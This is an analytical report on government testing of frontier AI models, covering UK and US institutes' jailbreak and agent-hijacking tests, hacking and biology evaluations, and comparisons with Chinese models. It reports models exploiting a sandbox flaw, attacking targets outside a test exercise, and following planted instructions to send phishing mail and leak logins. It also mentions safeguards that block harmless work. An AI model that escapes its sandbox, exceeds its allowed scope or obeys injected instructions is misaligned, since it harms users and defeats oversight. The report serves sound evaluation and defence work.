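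### OpenAI's agent and biology safeguards

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and software on a user's behalf, in July 2025. The CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version.

CAISI found two ordinary software security flaws in OpenAI's agent. It first thought that other protections would stop attackers from using them, but it then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, which worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

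A test of the model alone would probably have missed this attack because it depended on flaws in the surrounding software as well as the model's vulnerability to planted instructions. A conventional security review might have dismissed the software flaws as harmless, as CAISI did at first.

From May 2025, UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI's main model that summer. It submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI attacked the safeguards again after each round of changes.

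OpenAI had turned off its system for banning accounts during these tests and let UK AISI read the reasoning of its safety monitors. Some of the weaknesses would therefore have been much harder for a real attacker to find. According to OpenAI, UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings that would normally have led to a ban.

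### Questions with two uses

Models will normally refuse the requests in HarmBench. Chemists' questions are often harder to judge, because the same procedure can help a student finish an experiment or help someone make a weapon. DualChem, a benchmark published in October 2026 on a subject the government chose, tests how models handle such questions. Scale AI built it with advice from CAISSI and other government experts under their February 2025 cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

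DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. Scale keeps the data private. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that Scale tested more than 30 models. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

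Scale also directly measured how much a model helped people with dual-use tasks. Those with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and about 48% with one.

The models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Flagging a risk was only weakly related to refusing. Sehwag told FedScoop that she had expected more refusals of questions with high risk and little benefit, but the results did not show that pattern.

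Answering a flagged question is not necessarily a failure. The benchmark includes only questions that could have a legitimate purpose, and a model that refused everything with a possible harmful use would be of little help to a chemist. A more serious problem is that the models' severity ratings agreed only weakly with those of experts, so a developer could not solve this simply by training a model to refuse whatever it rates as dangerous.

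Research on biology suggests a similar gap in safeguards. Wang, Donoughe and Michael found that, despite safeguards, novices with access to language models did better on biosecurity-related tasks than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

### Whether the tests make products safer

The evidence that government testing improves products comes mainly from the two companies' accounts from September 2025. The ChatGPT Agent example is the most convincing, because OpenAI described a specific flaw, a working attack and a quick fix, and it had little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. But both companies chose what to disclose, and they would be unlikely to mention a weakness they had decided not to fix.

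Official confirmation adds little to the companies' accounts. CAISI (2025) published a short statement two weeks later that gave no measurements and referred readers to the companies' posts. The public learned of UK AISI's favorable judgment of the biology safeguards from OpenAI. CAISI could provide stronger evidence by attacking the repaired systems with new methods and publishing how much more effort the attacks took than before the repairs.

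New methods matter because a fix may stop only the attack that prompted it. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that the Commerce Department then placed under export controls. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

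The 99% figure does not cover techniques that nobody had yet reported. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, as the Miami Herald reported, but he gave no test results.

It is also unclear how much danger the repair removed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic shared Amazon's findings with Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. After reading them, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the bypass was a real failure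 of the safeguards but gave attackers almost nothing new.

Developers do not expect to fix these problems permanently. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI, writing about its browsing agent Atlas, called prompt injection "an open challenge" that it expected to work on for years.

A more realistic goal is to make attacks slow and expensive, and some evidence suggests this has happened. Md Raz, a doctoral student at New York University, told CyberScoop (*Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*) that commercial models were getting harder to jailbreak with each release, although he thought coding tools were less careful. One researcher's experience is weak evidence, but a later comparison supports it for some companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an independent test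 of the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300.

Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with the center since 2024, while Google DeepMind and xAI had announced their agreements less than three months before the comparison. That fits the claim that repeated testing helps, but four models are too few to establish it, and the first two companies may have invested more in safeguards. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards.

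## Testing of American models since 2025

After the report on o1 in December 2024, the public learned about the center's tests of new American models mostly from their developers. Some developers include a few paragraphs on outside testers in a model's system card, the document that describes their own tests at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, has two such passages on the center. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers a model much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, but its chapters on biology, hacking and safeguards don't mention any tests by the center.

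The table lists tests of individual models since 2025, followed by the newest releases. "Unconfirmed" means that the center may or may not have tested the model.

| Date | Model | Subject | Access | Public result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Hijacking of agents | Model already released | Success rates | US AISI |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Safeguards | Before and after release, with levels of protection from none to full | Types of weakness, no scores | Anthropic |
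| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Security of the product | Early access, then the released version | Two flaws and an attack that worked about half the time | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Biology and hacking | Before release, with normal and with reduced refusals | Findings in words, no scores | OpenAI |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards | Old and new safeguards | Favorable verdict, no scores | Anthropic |
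| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None reported for biology, hacking or safeguards | – | – | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – |
| By December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 | Unconfirmed | – | – | – |

CAISI probably also tested GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 2025. CAISI's study of cheating covered GPT-5's attempts at Cybench, and CAISI later compared GPT-5.5 with a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which does not refuse requests. OpenAI presumably supplied that version. Neither account gives GPT-5's scores or shows whether CAISI had the model before its release.

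Some of the tests in the table also covered more than the published results. Anthropic mentions that the government testers could benchmark capabilities using versions of its 2025 models that did not refuse requests, but it describes only what they found about safeguards.

### What CAISI found in GPT-5.5

OpenAI gave CAISI two versions of GPT-5.5 before its release on 23 April 2026. One was a "representative launch checkpoint", a saved copy of the model close to the one customers would get. The other refused fewer requests.

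In biology, CAISI worked with other parts of the government to test whether the model could give experts technical help in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. According to OpenAI, the tests did not indicate a "broad increase" in such capabilities over the helpful-only GPT-5.

The word "broad" leaves room for an increase in one narrow area, and the baseline, GPT-5, was already a capable model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biology, as it had the model's recent predecessors. It gives that rating when it thinks a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-5.5 in the same month, found that it exceeded every human expert's score on tests of biological knowledge, and considered its potential to help experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern. SecureBio's findings are compatible with CAISI's, because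 CAISI measured the change since GPT-5 while SecureBio compared the model with people and with other current models.

GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag hacking challenges and on a benchmark for discovering software flaws. CAISI also had security experts try the model on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws and choosing targets. The experts used the launch version, switching to the version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. They found GPT-5.5 marginally better than GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming.

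UK AISI tested the same model's hacking ability, and OpenAI published the scores. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% ± 12.9% within five attempts, compared with 71.4% ± 19.8% for GPT-5.4. These figures are consistent with 95% confidence intervals on a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. A lead of only four tasks would explain why UK AISI said GPT-5.5's lead over the other models was within the margin of error.

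UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders. The attack was a chain of 32 steps that UK AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts, while GPT-5.4 never did. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.5 was still improving at the highest computing budget tested, so a better-funded attacker might succeed more often.

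In tests by Irregular, the private testing laboratory, GPT-5.5 solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios and GPT-5.4 solved 5. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier models, but it was the only one of the three outside hacking testers whose results appeared without scores, so the size of the lead is unclear. OpenAI published another government's scores, which suggests that the restriction came from the US government, although the company does not explain the difference.

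### The same mention beside the 2024 report

The table compares the published account of the American tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capabilities with what OpenAI published about CAISI's work on GPT-5.5.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the account | US AISI and UK AISI | OpenAI |
| Biology tasks | Five named parts of LAB-Bench, a public benchmark | Unspecified scenarios relevant to national security |
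| Hacking tasks | Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges | Unnamed challenges, an unnamed benchmark and questioning by experts |
| Attempts and limits | Ten attempts per hacking challenge, each of up to 100 messages | Not given |
| Models for comparison | The earlier Claude and two OpenAI models | Earlier OpenAI models only |
| Scores | Success rates with standard errors; bar charts for biology | None |
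| Problems during testing | Described, with the repairs | None described, apart from refusals |

An outsider with access to the 2024 model could run the same 40 hacking challenges and compare the number solved with the 13 that US AISI recorded. Publishing the numbers also exposed mistakes, such as two different scores in the o1 report for the same British hacking tasks.

Readers can do little more than compare CAISI's description of GPT-5.5 with other evidence, and the two agree. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12, which is consistent with a marginal increase. On OpenAI's biochemistry test, GPT-5.5 scored 32.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 31.0%. But readers can't tell from this comparison whether CAISI's evaluation had a faulty prompt, a broken tool or too few tasks to support its conclusion.

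*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) argues that publishing results lets third parties scrutinize the methods behind them. Developers already share many details with national institutes, but testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure, which makes review by a wider group more valuable.

The testing probably improved between 2024 and 2026, although less was published about it. The biology questions of 2024 covered only ordinary research skills. In 2026 CAISI tested whether a model could help experts in scenarios that worry the government, with the ability to get around its refusals. This is much closer to what officials want to know. It also gives CAISI a good reason to keep the biology scenarios secret, but publishing the number of hacking tasks and the size of the lead would have helped an attacker very little.

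### The newest releases

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its risk framework. During OpenAI's own tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and turned them into working attacks without expert guidance. Before the release, OpenAI announced that it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model's capabilities.

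OpenAI then reported biology tests by SecureBio and hacking tests by Irregular. Four private organizations and SecureBio tested the safeguards. UK AISI was the only government body with a reported result, and it had tested Astra's behavior rather than its hacking ability. It placed Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

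The center's known tests have not examined whether a model stays within its instructions, and the Commerce Department did not mention this when it set out the center's tasks in June 2025. But hacking is central to the center's mandate, so it is odd that OpenAI described CAISI's work on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated below Critical, but reported no such work on the stronger model's hacking abilities. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary for the launch, does not mention a government test either.

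There are several possible reasons for OpenAI's silence about CAISI in September. CAISI may not have tested Astra, or may have finished too late for the card. The government may have asked OpenAI not to describe the work. A test could also have taken place under the White House's separate framework. Because OpenAI named CAISI in April, its later silence is better evidence of a change than silence from a company that never discusses government tests, but it does not show that no test happened.

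There is less evidence of testing by the center for Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic cites METR's outside testing of AI research ability in its summary for Mythos 5, and UK AISI's simulated networks for hacking by Claude Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two models, released on 9 November 2026, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, has a section on METR's report on the new model's capabilities. Each of these statements concerns a particular test, so they do not rule out work by the center.

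The center is not confirmed to have tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or any model from Microsoft or xAI, but that does not mean their developers have denied or omitted a test. NIST named none of their models when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That figure suggests much more activity than the list of named models does.

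The word "such" refers to the preceding sentence, which covers evaluations before models are publicly available "as well as post-deployment assessment and other research". The figure may therefore include tests of models already on sale, and perhaps studies that did not assess a new model, so it does not mean that CAISI had examined 40 models before release.

NIST also did not explain what it counts as one evaluation. GPT-5.5 could count once as a model or twice, for biology and hacking, and a repeat test of changed safeguards might count again. The starting date is also unclear. The count averages about two evaluations a month if it goes back to the agreements of August 2024, or almost four a month if it covers only the period since the center became CAISI.

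The count probably excludes the assessments of Chinese models, because the sentence before it is about agreements with developers. But the center also has to run American models when it compares the two countries' systems, and it might count those runs as assessments after release.

Accounts from the center and the developers show that it had tested at least six American models or products by the date of the announcement: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.5. GPT-5 is probably a seventh. Even if every model counted twice, most of the 40 would remain unidentified. Some may be unreleased models. Claude Mythos Preview would fit that description, since Anthropic had decided in April not to make it generally available and gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work, but NIST did not name it or any other unreleased model.

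The center tested the American models Claude and o1 in 2024, before it examined the Chinese model DeepSeek. OpenAI had also described CAISI's work on GPT-5.5 twelve days before Nextgov/FCW reported the May agreements. The Nextgov/FCW article wrongly implied that the center had examined DeepSeek before any American models.

### What "tested by the government" can mean

In a list of its safety measures, Anthropic names the center, UK AISI and METR among the organizations it has worked with to test its models. It doesn't specify which models each organization tested, when, or what they found. The list supports the claim that the center has tested at least one Anthropic model, but a customer could not tell from it whether the center had examined the model they were buying. OpenAI's brief mention of government testing in the o1 card had the same weakness until the institutes published their report.

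Published accounts of testing sometimes omit even the tester's name. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity and did not name the partner in its summary.

The version tested can also differ from the version released. SecureBio tested two copies of GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April, two weeks before release, and OpenAI acknowledges they differed slightly from the final model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released version. OpenAI called CAISI's copy "representative" but did not say when CAISI tested it, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model changed afterward.

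Late changes by a developer can make a safeguard test out of date, as happened with UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final setup worked because the version it received had a configuration error. The only test it completed was therefore of safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced.

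GPT-5.5 Pro uses the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but more computing power for each answer. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to Pro's, but Pro scored 39.3% on the biochemistry test, seven points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not report that CAISI tested Pro separately, so CAISI's finding about biology may not hold for Pro.

The timing of CAISI's tests limited what they could influence. CAISI found its attack on ChatGPT Agent in the released product, which let OpenAI repair the flaws but came too late to affect the decision to release. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and then withdrawn it under the export controls of June 2026, so CAISI's test of the model's new safeguards came after the first release but could still inform the second.

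*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* comes from the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. The abbreviation is easy to confuse with CAISI and CAISSI. Simula compared the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they were. It did not test the models, and its analysis has no connection to the American center's evaluations.

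## Published evaluations of Chinese models and how they were received

Since 2025 the center has published much more about Chinese models than about the American ones it tests before release. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it issued five evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and each evaluation included scores.

Access partly explains the difference. All three companies release open-weight models, so CAISI can download the weights and test them without asking the developer or promising to keep anything confidential. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to study frontier Chinese models and publish evaluations of them, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

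These reports also contain scores for American models, which CAISI tests for comparison. In April 2026 OpenAI described CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 without giving any numbers. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published eight days after GPT-5.5's release, CAISI (2026) reported GPT-5.5's scores on nine benchmarks, including 71% on a set of difficult hacking challenges.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

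CAISI published its first and broadest report on 30 September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models: R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Of the four, only gpt-oss has open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones that it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

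NIST reported that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. The table gives scores for eight of the benchmarks as percentages of tasks solved. CAISI published these scores that December alongside its results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
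|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
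| SMT 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (harder mathematics contest) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek's V3.1 trailed GPT-5, the leading American model, by 34 points on the hacking benchmark Cybench. If CAISI used all 40 challenges, that gap is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. On MMLU-Pro, the two models were less than a point apart. V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison that users could also download, on six of the eight benchmarks and did worse only on the two hacking ones.

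The cost comparison surprised people more, because DeepSeek was known for its low prices. CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. A model with a lower price per token (the small unit of text by which developers bill) can still cost more per solved task if it needs far more tokens to reach an answer.

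### Hijacking, jailbreaks and political narratives

CAISI reported larger gaps in security. In its hijacking tests, agents using R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents using the American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not how often the attacks succeeded.

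CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

The political test measured how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. According to the later Kimi evaluation, CAISI has a list of party talking points for each question and scores a model by the average share its answers agree with. CAISI had expanded its question set by then, so the Kimi scores are not comparable with those in the first report.

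Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. An American company that uses the model in English would see little of this agreement.

### What the later evaluations added

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025, although CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. A month after release, it had only about 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that the American gpt-oss had at least twice R1's downloads in its first month, which complicates NIST's account that Chinese models are spreading rapidly.

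The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 reversed the finding about cost. CAISI looked for American models that were not significantly weaker on public benchmarks and did not charge significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was still far behind the leading models at hacking on ExploitBench, a newer test. ExploitBench gives a model a version of the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the fix for a known flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached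 21.4% of the possible milestones, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI hid 31 public attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models.

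The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

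The last of the five reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. It reports that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. According to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), the leading American models averaged 76.2%. On average, they gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

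The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, apparently the 32-step one that UK AISI had used to test GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 had also completed it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

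### How the center estimates the gap

CAISI estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The estimate comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

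A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, weighting five subject areas equally. It then converts the abilities to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task.

On this scale, GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 Pro has 800. A lead of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI expresses the gap in months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Trend lines through each country's best models gave roughly the same lag.

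How far V4 Pro trails the leading models depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, rather than picking ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also used tasks that DeepSeek could not have trained on. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests of graduate-level science and contest mathematics, the gap was at most six points.

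CAISI gave no lag in months for GLM-5.2, but it matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025) and its hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The table's gaps for this model are the times between releases. Chris McGuire, a senior fellow interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interpreted the Kimi K3 results as a lag of about six months in hacking, a figure the two institutes did not give. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

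| Chinese model | Ability | American models at the same level | Gap | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's own results |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | Calculated from CAISI's match |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | Calculated from CAISI's match |
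| Kimi K3 | Hacking | Not named | About 6 months | McGuire |
| Open-weight models in general | Overall | Not named | 4 months | Mozilla |

These figures seem rough, judging by the scores behind the first and third rows. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that CAISI reported for both models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were never much more than two points apart, and each led on some. Yet CAISI matched one to a model from August 2025 and the other to a model from December. GLM-5.2 was somewhat better at hacking, which explains part of the difference. CAISI also omitted from GLM-5.2's published scores an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro trailed badly. "Six to eight months" is a fair summary of the lag CAISI found, but the two-month difference between the models may not mean that China was catching up.

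The estimate for Kimi K3 is weaker still. The institutes tested it before Moonshot had posted the weights, and the way the company hosted it limited them to a few tests. Its overall hacking score comes only from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, and the institutes did not name the American models in the average. They also gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on that benchmark, without explaining why it differed from the 21.4% in the assessment CAISI had published six days earlier.

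### Objections to the comparisons

The harshest criticism of the 2025 report came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He called the report a political hit piece and complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with heavily guarded commercial models instead of other open models, such as Meta's Llama, or older American models.

He overlooked gpt-oss, which was in the comparison. But his criticism does apply to NIST's summary, which mostly compares DeepSeek with the best American models and omits that V3.1 beat gpt-oss on most benchmarks. He also thought gpt-oss was very easy to jailbreak. NIST's summary gives only a combined figure of 8% for the American models, so it can't be used to check his claim.

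The center had already made part of the comparison with older American models. In a 2024 joint exercise with US AISI, UK AISI got an earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with almost 99% of harmful requests on a single attempt. The requests and the attack were different, so this figure is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's 94%. But it suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025 resembled those of a leading American model from the year before, which is less alarming than the comparison of 94% with 8%.

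Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is harder to accept. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, but keeping it private also prevents developers from training on it. The gap also appears on CTF-Archive, a public set of hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 71% there, while CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32% from a sample of the tasks.

The 2025 cost finding was fragile for a different reason. MEXC notes that CAISI used the prices of the companies' online services, although anyone with suitable hardware can run DeepSeek's models locally. It also cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that DeepSeek's newly released versions performed equally well at less than half the price. If those versions used about as many tokens as the old ones, they would have been at least 20% cheaper than GPT-5-mini, and NIST's heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S.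 models" would have been out of date when it appeared.

### Downloaded weights and hosted services

Hartford argued that the report deliberately blurred the differences between three ways of using DeepSeek: through the company's own app, through another firm's servers, or on the user's own computer. The app sends prompts to servers in China, which he accepted as a real concern, but a downloaded copy sends nothing back. He also stressed that CAISI had found no backdoors or spyware in the weights.

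NIST's summary does not claim that it found any. It also does not specify whether CAISI tested downloaded copies or DeepSeek's online service. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI downloaded the Z.ai and DeepSeek weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the security results apply to the downloaded copies that Hartford recommends. They do not show what either company's app does with users' data. CAISI warned that tests of the companies' online services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

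Running a model locally does not prevent hijacking either. An agent on the user's own machine can read a malicious email and send a password to the email's author without DeepSeek being involved. Hartford himself advised developers to test every model and add a separate filter for requests and answers.

Those filters complicate the comparison. In the 2026 safeguard tests, the American models ran with their developers' extra filters on, while the Chinese models had none. CAISI explained that users would receive the models this way, which is true for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and adds no filter. A company that installs its own filter should get better results than CAISI did, but the assessment acknowledges that someone who wants the model to help with crimes can remove its refusals altogether.

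Weak safeguards can sometimes help the user. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use an American model in its defense but found it too restricted. It then turned to a Chinese open model, which was much more useful, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). CAISI lists GLM-5.2's assistance with attack code among its shortcomings, but defenders can need that same assistance.

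### Security findings and trade policy

Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's data do not support claims that broad. The only foreign models CAISI had tested were three from one Chinese company. "Dominates" reasonably describes GPT-5's lead on Cybench, but not a lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro.

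Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies generalized in the same way, telling Axios that the evaluation confirmed that "PRC models are easier to subvert". GLM-5.2 later resisted public hijacking attacks, which showed that this was not true of all Chinese models. Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. By July 2026 the administration was reportedly considering a wider ban on Chinese models.

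The results of the political test are also easy to overstate. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of questions to models from several countries. Most of the models, including American ones, gave answers more favorable to China when asked in the simplified Chinese used in mainland China than in English, though the effect was much larger in Chinese models. The slant generally shrank when a model was told that a US company was using it, and apparently also when Chinese models ran as coding agents. Some Chinese models readily criticized their government. These results support CAISI's finding of a real difference between the countries' models, but its size depends on the language and the setting. Hartford also objected, correctly, that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. It didn't do so because its mandate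 covers only foreign influence.

He concluded that the report was industrial policy in the form of security research. The mandate does mix the two, and a security report has no obvious need for download counts and prices. But CAISI's later findings are hard to explain as promotion of American products. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than its nearest American competitor and that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. The bias is easier to see in the official statements and the choice of models for public reports than in the measurements.

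### What buyers and other researchers gain

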